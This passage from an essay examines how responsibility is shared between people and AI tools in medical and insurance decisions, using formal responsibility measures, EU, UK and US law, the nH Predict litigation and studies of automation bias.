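The forecast was too pessimistic because of how the developers counted deaths. Suppose that Ana's daughter would have continued treatment if she had seen an accurate forecast, and that the developers, the hospital and the physician could each have corrected the error. The outcome then depended on each of them and on the daughter, so all four have a degree of responsibility of 1. Floridi's default also gives everyone full responsibility.

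The measure is also useful before anything goes wrong. If three people check the label on a scan and any one of them would catch a mix-up, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the safe result. The ward could lose two of the checks and still be safe.

### Adding what people believed

The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, including facts that nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the average of a person's degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

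In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. On Ana's committee, a member voting to stop in a secret ballot might think it equally likely that the other four will all agree with her or will split evenly. Her degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so her degree of blame for the decision is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 2/3, whatever the actual count.

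It is hard to decide whose beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. His blame is 0 if we judge him by what he believed, but high if we judge him by what he should have known. Ana's physician is in the same position if he should have asked how the tool counted deaths, and we cannot use the formula to determine whether he should have. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies a similar approach to decisions that people and AI systems make together, and bases each party's blame on what it could be expected to know.

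### Stricter tests and shares that add up

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a more demanding test. A person is responsible only if, at some point, she could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In a secret ballot, no committee member is in that position, even if the vote ends 3 to 2. In one example, a dean avoids an unpopular decision by handing it to a committee of three. None of the three is responsible for the result, but the dean is, because he could have made the decision himself.

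Voting aloud changes this. If the first two members of Ana's committee vote to continue treatment and the other three then vote to stop, all three are responsible, because each could have settled the matter by voting to continue. If the first three members vote to stop, nobody is responsible.

Naumov and Tao prove that, if everyone can see the earlier moves, a procedure always leaves somebody responsible only if it always gives one person, at some stage, the power to decide either way. They call this an elected dictatorship. Their *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) covers the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible at once, and shows that only an elected dictatorship can prevent this when people act in turn. A hospital that wants exactly one person to answer for Ana's treatment would therefore have to give that person control over it, which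 may be unwise if shared control prevents mistakes.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, to calculate shares that do add up. In their calculation, the parties commit to their actual choices one at a time, in random order, while everyone who has not yet committed does whatever would best prevent the harm. A party's share is the average rise in the probability of harm when that party commits.

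In one example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance, so the risk of a crash would still have been 12% if both had braked. If the first car is the first to decide not to brake, its decision raises the risk from 12% to 60%. If it decides second, the risk rises from 20% to 100%. The average increase is 64 percentage points, and the same calculation gives the second car 24. These add up to 88 points, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The car with the better chance of stopping has the larger share, which fits the Dutch court's reasoning about the moored boats.

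The three approaches give quite different results for a member of Ana's committee who votes with the majority in a secret ballot:

| Vote | Chockler and Halpern | Naumov and Tao | Mu and Najib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1/3 | Not responsible | 1/5 |
| 4 to 1 | 1/2 | Not responsible | 1/4 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | Not responsible | 1/3 |

These columns are all valid because they measure different things: how close the vote came to being decisive, whether the member could have prevented the result alone, and each contributor's share of one unit of responsibility.

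When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers have to work out which agent was responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems. They attributed each failure to a single agent, the one that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The three experts who labelled the logs were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

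Language models can now do part of the work of tracing a failure to its source. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer logs, but the exact step in only 36%. The smaller models it examined contained more information about the faulty step than their answers did. For one of them, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found the step in 48% of the shorter logs, compared with 14% for the best prompting method.

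Choosing the earliest mistake makes sense for debugging because it shows developers where to start, but it is less suitable for judging people. In Ana's case, it would assign all the responsibility to the tool's developers because their error came first, even though the hospital could have caught it.

### Measuring influence with entropy

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) wanted a measure that designers could use in advance. They objected that Chockler and Halpern's formula deals with one known set of actions and one outcome, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases. Their measure uses entropy, a concept from information theory.

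Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a result before we see it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The general formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each possible result, and we add up the terms for all the results. −log₂ *p* is often called the surprise of a result. It is 1 bit for a result with a 50% chance and about 3.3 bits for one with a 10% chance. Entropy is the average surprise. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is (0.9 × 0.15) + (0.1 × 3.32), or about 0.47 bits.

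Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about X after we learn Y. It is zero if Y fully determines X.

Douer and Meyer apply this to the action that a person and a machine produce together. The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the action once we know everything the machine measured, concluded and selected, divided by the total uncertainty about the action. If the machine gives only a single piece of advice, Y, and the person always makes the final choice, X, the definition reduces to:

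human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose a clinician receives yes-or-no advice, split evenly, and follows it 90% of the time in both directions. Her actions are also split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the advice reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so her share is about 0.47. If she follows the advice 99% of the time, her share is about 0.08. The measure is far from linear, since departing from the advice in one case in ten gives her almost half the responsibility.

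Douer and Meyer analyzed the example of an autonomous weapon that classifies targets, with an operator who can overrule it. They assumed the operator makes the best possible use of the machine's output. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%, whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

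### Comparing the prediction with behaviour

Real people do not use machines perfectly, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. Participants played a factory quality inspector who had to decide whether a rectangle on a screen came from a group of shorter, intact items or longer, defective ones. The two groups overlapped in length, so length alone was not always enough to tell them apart. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item.

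The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw intact and defective items that overlapped a lot, which made these participants weak judges, and half saw items that were easier to tell apart. Each person worked with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, right 87% of the time. They completed 100 trials with each, and the first 50 were mainly practice. Participants earned a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

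A second experiment, with 30 weak judges, compared the strong system with a version that raised far more false alarms in order to miss almost no defects. After using each system, participants rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Judge and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak judge, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
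| Strong judge, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong judge, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak judge, strong system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak judge, strong system with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Predicted shares correlated with measured shares at 0.98, and measured shares with felt shares at 0.94. Both figures come from only six group averages, so they are weak evidence about individuals. In both experiments, the model was badly wrong in one situation, when weak judges had a strong system. These judges kept more than three times the predicted share because they overrated their own ability. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

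The ratings were based on questions about how much participants had used the system and whether they could have managed without it, which is narrower than a sense of responsibility. A separate question was whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak judges who had used the strong system in the first experiment gave this an average rating of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The questions are worded too differently for a strict comparison, but the answers suggest that people can think they contributed little and still expect a human to answer for the result.

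### Judging a single decision

Ana's daughter would want to know about one decision, but entropy describes only a whole pattern of behaviour. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge this limit and add two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other scores how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew.

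In one worked example, which could describe a nurse and an alarm, a real problem is present in 20% of cases. The alarm sounds, and on that evidence alone the chance of a problem is 72%. On the nurse's own observation alone, it would be 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, so she ignores the alarm, but the alarm was right.

The combined estimate is much closer to the nurse's own than to the alarm's, so her share of the information is about 79%. To score her action, Douer and Meyer assign 10 to a correct decision of either kind, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a missed problem. Ignoring the alarm has an expected value of 7.6, and acting on it has an expected value of −8.4. She made the better choice, so she gets the full score of 1 for reasonableness, despite the bad result.

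An action that falls short of the best one scores *e*^(−d), where *d* is the difference in expected value. A shortfall of 1 point gives 0.37, and a shortfall of 10 gives almost 0, so the score depends on the scale someone chose for the values. This dependence is already awkward for alarms, and in Ana's case someone would first have to put numbers on death and severe disability.

### Random departures and careful agreement

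The model treats none of the variation in decisions as random noise, so it attributes to the person everything that the machine does not explain. If a clinician rolls a ten-sided die before each decision and does the opposite of the advice whenever she rolls a 1, her share is 0.47, the same as that of a colleague who overrules the advice in one case out of ten for excellent reasons. If she ignored the advice and tossed a coin, her share would be 1. A clinician who always did the opposite of the advice would have a share of 0, because the advice would still predict every decision she made.

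A clinician who examines every patient thoroughly, reaches her own conclusion before looking at the advice, and agrees with it 99% of the time has a share of 0.08. So does a colleague who approves everything unread but clicks the wrong button once in a hundred cases. Their shares are equal because entropy measures how well the advice predicts the action, not whether the advice caused it.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both of these clinicians a degree of 1 for any decision that took effect because of their choice, but the tool's degree depends on which clinician used it. The tool has a degree of 1 with the careless clinician, who would have acted differently if the advice had been different, and 0 with the careful clinician, who would have done the same thing anyway. To use this difference, an investigator has to know what the clinician would have done without the advice, which the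 hospital's records rarely show.

The 2023 measures handle these cases better. The die-roller scores close to 0 for reasonableness when she follows the die against strong evidence. The clinician who never looks at the patient contributes none of the information. The careful clinician contributes half if her own evidence and the tool's give the same probabilities. But an investigator would need to know what each of them saw.

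All of these formulas measure causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's blame measure adds part of the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, and the reasonableness score adds a standard of good judgement. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, though they say moral questions seem to require both. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, but people also consider motives. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments by Lagnado and Channon in which participants rated intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal, as well as more blameworthy.

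These numbers do not determine who is accountable or liable. Ana's physician owes her daughter an explanation whether his share is 0.08 or 0.8. The hospital could still treat a low share as a warning. If its physicians score 0.08 across several hundred decisions, it should find out whether they check the tool's advice before approving it.

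## The difference between informing, recommending and deciding

A hospital whose physicians almost always follow a tool's output can still call the tool advisory. Vendors and insurers also like the word, because it leaves the decision, and often the liability, with somebody else. We therefore need definitions based on how people use a system rather than on its label.

A system informs a decision if it supplies facts or forecasts and leaves people to judge which option is best. It recommends if it ranks the options or picks one, but a person has to accept the recommendation before anything happens. It decides if its output settles what happens, either because no person is involved or because the person involved has no realistic chance of changing the result.

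Ana's tool informs, because it only gives a forecast. If it also rated comfort care as the better option, it would be recommending. Comfort care would mean taking her off the ventilator and treating only her pain and distress. If the hospital withdrew ventilation from every patient whose chance of independence fell below some figure, the tool would be deciding, even if a physician signed each order but had no power to refuse.

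Four questions help to tell these apart in practice:

| Question | Informing | Recommending | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options? | People at the bedside | Either they or the system's designers | Usually the designers |
| Who weighs the outcomes? | People at the bedside | The system, though people can weigh them again | The system |
| Can a person depart from the output, and at what cost? | Yes, by discounting the forecast | Yes, at little cost | No, or only at a high cost |
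| Do people in fact depart from it? | When they have reason to | When they have reason to | Rarely, even with good reason |

The question about weighing outcomes separates informing from recommending, and the last two questions separate recommending from deciding. One hospital might let Ana's physician overrule a recommendation with one click. Another might require him to write a justification, find a colleague to countersign it and explain his total number of overrides at his annual review. Both hospitals could truthfully say that he was free to disagree, so the difficulty of overruling a recommendation can be easy to miss.

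A careful clinician may agree with a tool as often as a careless one, so it is hard to tell from the rate of agreement whether clinicians would depart from the tool's output when they should. Cases where the clinician had good evidence that the tool was wrong are more useful, and experiments show that people often follow a machine's advice even then.

A system can also move from informing to recommending without any change to its software. Suppose the hospital tells staff to propose comfort care whenever a patient's chance of independence is below 25%. Ana's 20% forecast then works as a recommendation for comfort care. The developers may never hear of this policy, and a family that sees only the forecast may not know about it either.

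### Original and derivative decisions

Some decisions set the aims, and others carry them out. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, calls these original and derivative decisions. The governing body of a sport makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he applies them. A university makes an original decision when it sets its admissions criteria, and its tutors make derivative ones when they choose the applicants who best fit.

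Alrawashdeh uses the distinction to trace responsibility. In her main example, a woman in her early twenties comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines treat young women as low-risk for heart problems, so the nurse places her far down the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh holds their writers responsible, because the nurse's job was to apply them and he did so correctly. But perhaps nobody is responsible, since even the best guidelines will fail some patients.

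Her argument about computers builds on this. On her view, holding someone responsible means having attitudes such as resentment or gratitude towards them, and these make sense only towards a moral agent, someone who can grasp moral reasons. She thinks a computer could not fully grasp why killing or torture is wrong unless it were conscious and could feel pain. An original decision by a computer could therefore leave a responsibility gap. She concludes that computers should make only derivative decisions, and only when a person is willing to take responsibility for them.

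Excusing the nurse for following the guidelines seems too generous. If the young woman turned grey and began to sweat, we would expect him to call a doctor whatever the guidelines said. Rules rarely cover everything, so the person applying them has to notice when a case falls outside them. A machine that applies the same guidelines may never receive the information that would reveal such a case.

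Alrawashdeh admits that the line between original and derivative decisions is often unclear, and medicine has many unclear cases. A guideline might tell staff to stop treatment "when it no longer benefits the patient". Applying it looks like a derivative decision, but someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit, which is most of the question. If a hospital had a machine apply that guideline, it would be delegating an original decision.

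What kind of decision a recommending system makes depends on who sets its weights, which are the importance it gives to each outcome. If Ana's daughter enters them, the system carries out her judgement. If the developers choose them, the developers have made an original decision, perhaps without noticing. A system that learns its weights from past practice is harder to classify. Suppose developers trained a program to imitate the advice that physicians at five hospitals had given to families. Its weights would reflect some mixture of those physicians' values, including their prejudices about disability, even though nobody had chosen that mixture as a policy.

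Alrawashdeh's condition about willingness suggests a remedy. A hospital could examine the learned weights, test the program on sample cases and formally adopt or reject it. The hospital would then have made the original decision and could answer for it. This only works if the hospital can find out what the weights are, which may be difficult with a large model.

Some writers go further and would bar machines from acting on their own wherever people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reply that declining to act is also a moral choice and gives up whatever good the machine might have done. Declining to act is a moral choice in Ana's case, because the ventilator keeps running until somebody stops it. But a machine can stay silent while people decide, so it does not follow that the machine should choose.

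### Why a ranking contains a value judgement

In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) objected to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, because it ranked cancer treatments by survival. Many patients would accept a shorter life to avoid months of severe side effects, and a ranking by survival puts the treatment they prefer lower down.

She feared a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best". The danger arises when the values in a system are both fixed and hidden. Her alternative was "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's goals and might help doctors and patients discuss them. She left open how such a system would work in a clinic and whether it would overcome the existing problems with shared decision-making.

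Ana's forecast shows how much the values matter. To turn it into a recommendation, we have to put every outcome on one scale. Let comfort care score 0 and independent life score 1. Death under treatment also scores 0, but continued treatment is unpleasant whatever the outcome, so we subtract 0.25 for its burden. The value of surviving with severe disability is the hard part, so we call it *v* and leave it open. With the tool's chances of 20% for independence, 35% for severe disability and 45% for death, the expected score for continuing treatment is:

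(0.20 × 1) + (0.35 × *v*) + (0.45 × 0) − 0.25 = 0.35*v* − 0.05

Continuing is better than comfort care if this is above 0, which happens when *v* is greater than 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. So the same forecast supports opposite recommendations:

| Value judgement | Score for continuing | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Only survival counts (*v* = 1, no burden) | 0.55 | Continue |
| Severe disability is worth half as much as independence (*v* = 0.5) | 0.125 | Continue |
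| Severe disability is no better than death (*v* = 0) | −0.05 | Comfort care |
| Severe disability is worse than death (*v* = −0.2) | −0.12 | Comfort care |

The top row corresponds to McDougall's complaint. A system that ranks by survival in effect values severe disability the same as independence and ignores the burden of treatment on the patient. A column headed "one-year survival" looks like plain fact, but few people would agree to the values behind it if someone stated them openly.

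The burden is also a value judgement. If we lower it from 0.25 to 0.15, continuing is better even when *v* is 0, and if we raise it to 0.40, continuing is better only when *v* exceeds 0.57. The method also assumes that Ana would want to maximise an average. She might instead have cared more about ruling out the worst outcome than about almost anything else, and no choice of *v* would fully capture that.

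Factual errors can still change the decision. In the earlier version of the case, the tool had counted deaths wrongly and Ana's true chance of independence was 35%. With that figure and a burden of 0.25, the chance of independence alone outweighs the burden by 0.10, so continuing is better for anyone who thinks severe disability is no worse than death. The error would have misled a family with a *v* between 0 and 0.14, but a family with a *v* of 0.5 would have continued treatment anyway.

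McDougall's paper started a debate in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited. Her main critic, Ezio Di Nucci, thought she had confused AI with machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. He also thought she had overlooked how large datasets could make medicine more personal, and had failed to separate evidence-based advice from decision-making.

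The objection about terminology is weak, because a simple formula that someone wrote by hand could also rank treatments by survival. The point about personalised medicine is stronger, but it mostly concerns forecasts. Millions of extra records might refine Ana's forecast from 20% to 23%, but they would not provide her value for *v* unless they also covered what people like her care about.

Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions limits McDougall's conclusion, because Watson only recommended treatments, and doctors and patients remained free to choose others. But a patient who doesn't know that the ranking ignores side effects has little reason to use that freedom. McDougall's criticism therefore still applies to recommendations, even if it overstates how far the machine has taken over the decision.

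A value-flexible system would ask Ana's daughter for *v*. That makes the judgement visible, but it's a strange thing to ask a frightened relative for, and her answer might change with the wording. It may be kinder to tell her what the recommendation depends on. The physician could say that continuing makes sense if her mother would have seen some real value in a severely disabled life, and ask her to talk about that.

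### European and British law

Lawmakers have had to make the same distinction, because many rights apply only when a machine makes the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee make the final choice.

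In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained only the general method, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender decided. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

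The court reasoned partly that if the lender alone had made a decision, the woman could not have used her right to an explanation against SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

Of the four questions, the court considered the one about what people actually do with the output. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, and the agency may not know which. The court also did not define "strongly".

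The SCHUFA case concerned contracts, but it is easy to imagine a court extending it to medical forecasts. If physicians at Ana's hospital proposed comfort care for nearly every patient with a forecast below 25%, her daughter's lawyer could argue that the forecast was the real decision. If the argument succeeded, the developers might have to explain how they had counted deaths.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or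 court can see the protected material and weigh the competing interests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may rely on automated decisions, including for contracts where a human could have decided instead.

Britain has moved further from the EU's text. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

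The Act is more permissive than the old law about most automated decisions, but an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data, which usually require either explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest. Ana cannot consent, so a British hospital would struggle to let software decide about her ventilator.

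The British test depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful", and a physician's two-minute sign-off would hardly qualify. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, so they could take a different view of a forecast that physicians nearly always adopt.

### The American test for clinical software

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from the control of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations,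 so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The last condition resembles the question of whether a person can depart from the output, but it is a useful addition because a clinician who is free to disagree still needs to know what she would be disagreeing with. The agency's guidance, revised in January 2026, calls for plain descriptions of the data, the logic and the known limitations. It also takes urgency into account, since a clinician with minutes to act can't review much.

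Under earlier guidance, the agency treated software that offered a single recommendation as a device, because it thought a professional should see a list of options. In the revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But whether only one option is appropriate can be a value judgement. A developer who thought severe disability was no better than death might sincerely conclude that comfort care was the only appropriate option for Ana.

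Ana's tool fails the first condition because it analyses her scans, so the FDA could regulate it as a device even if it explained its output well. A similar program that her daughter used at home would also fall outside the exemption, which covers only software for health professionals. The test concerns the software's intended use, so a product can pass because its maker designed it for careful review, even if busy physicians always skip the review.

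### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, depends on whether a tool called nH Predict informs people or decides for them. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool in managing care for Medicare Advantage members who leave hospital for a nursing facility. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal health programme that mainly covers older people. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of about six million other patients and estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility.

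Gene Lokken, the patient whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive and prominent critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

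The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors. It also alleges that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees had almost no freedom. If it applied to an average across patients, they could have extended one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

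UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. In this account, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. Only these physicians issue denials, without relying on nH Predict. Staff and families use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, similarly described the tool as a guide.

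UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be there, though it says the coordinators make the final choice. This role is limited but may be important, because a patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage earlier than one reviewed on day 21. The forecast could affect which cases reach the physician, and when, even if he decides each case honestly and never sees the forecast. Both sides' accounts could therefore be partly true.

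The forecast could also become a standard for how long Lokken *should* stay. It describes how long similar patients stayed, and it becomes a standard only if people treat it as one, as a 1% target would require. The average might also reflect insurers' earlier decisions to stop paying, in which case it would understate what patients needed.

News reports often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure is an allegation about how often denials are reversed on appeal, and it is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which is a different market. Potter cites figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, where patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise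 care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals.

By Potter's figures, about 96 of every 1,000 refusals failed on appeal. That number is troubling, but it is unknown how many of the 880 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. If UnitedHealth is right that physicians made the denials, the errors were the physicians' and not the tool's.

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise, which the court can answer without determining whether any particular patient deserved more care.

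Most of the evidence that could answer this is inside the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to release records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, which bear directly on the consequences of departing from a forecast. It did not have to produce the source code. The order mentions a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer began using naviHealth's human reviewers and the tool at the same time, so the rise doesn't show which of them caused it.

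*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) includes an unusual measure of damages, the extra premium the plaintiffs paid for a human review that they say they never received. On this theory, a member could have lost money even if a physician would have reached the same result. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

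On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), which denied all liability. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a trial-ready date of December 2027. The September order extended one deadline to October and required the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later. As of September 2026, the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

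Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Potter also describes a case against Cigna, whose doctors allegedly used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is accurate, a physician formally made every denial but had no time to read the claims.

### California's rule on denials of care

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant area, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but the tool may not base its output solely on data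 about groups of other patients.

The duty to consider individual circumstances is the valuable part of the Act, because without it an insurer could comply by having a physician approve a list of denials. A doctor who denied one claim per second would violate this duty, though a regulator would have to find out to enforce it. The Act also deliberately lets software approve care, but not deny it, without a physician. This makes sense as protection for patients, because a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can keep a patient from recovering.

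The Act offers less protection against subtler influence. If a physician properly considered each denial, the Act might not stop an insurer from using a forecast to choose when to review a patient, or from judging its staff by how closely patients' stays match the forecast.

It probably would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California. As Judge Tunheim explains in his ruling, federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency. Federal rules already require these plans to have a physician or another suitable professional review denials based on medical necessity. UnitedHealth says its physicians did this in every case, but the plaintiffs say the real decision came earlier.

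## What people do with a machine's advice

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, Europe's Article 22 and the American rules on clinical software all treat a person who receives a machine's output, and is free to reject it, as the one who decides. Researchers can test this assumption by changing the advice and seeing whether people's decisions change with it. Good advice should have some effect, but the worry is that people follow bad advice almost as readily.

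Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clinician may act on a bad recommendation, or may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as could happen with the sepsis tool in Mello's teaching case. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a tool that is usually right because they once saw it fail.

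### Clinicians who receive wrong answers

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

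Physicians using language models have the same problem, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the suggestions were error-free. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

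About 70% of participants chose to look at the AI's suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

Both groups received advice, so the trial didn't test whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

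*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers before and after advice. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each question, they saw the answer given by CORA, a system that uses a language model to search and cite medical sources. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

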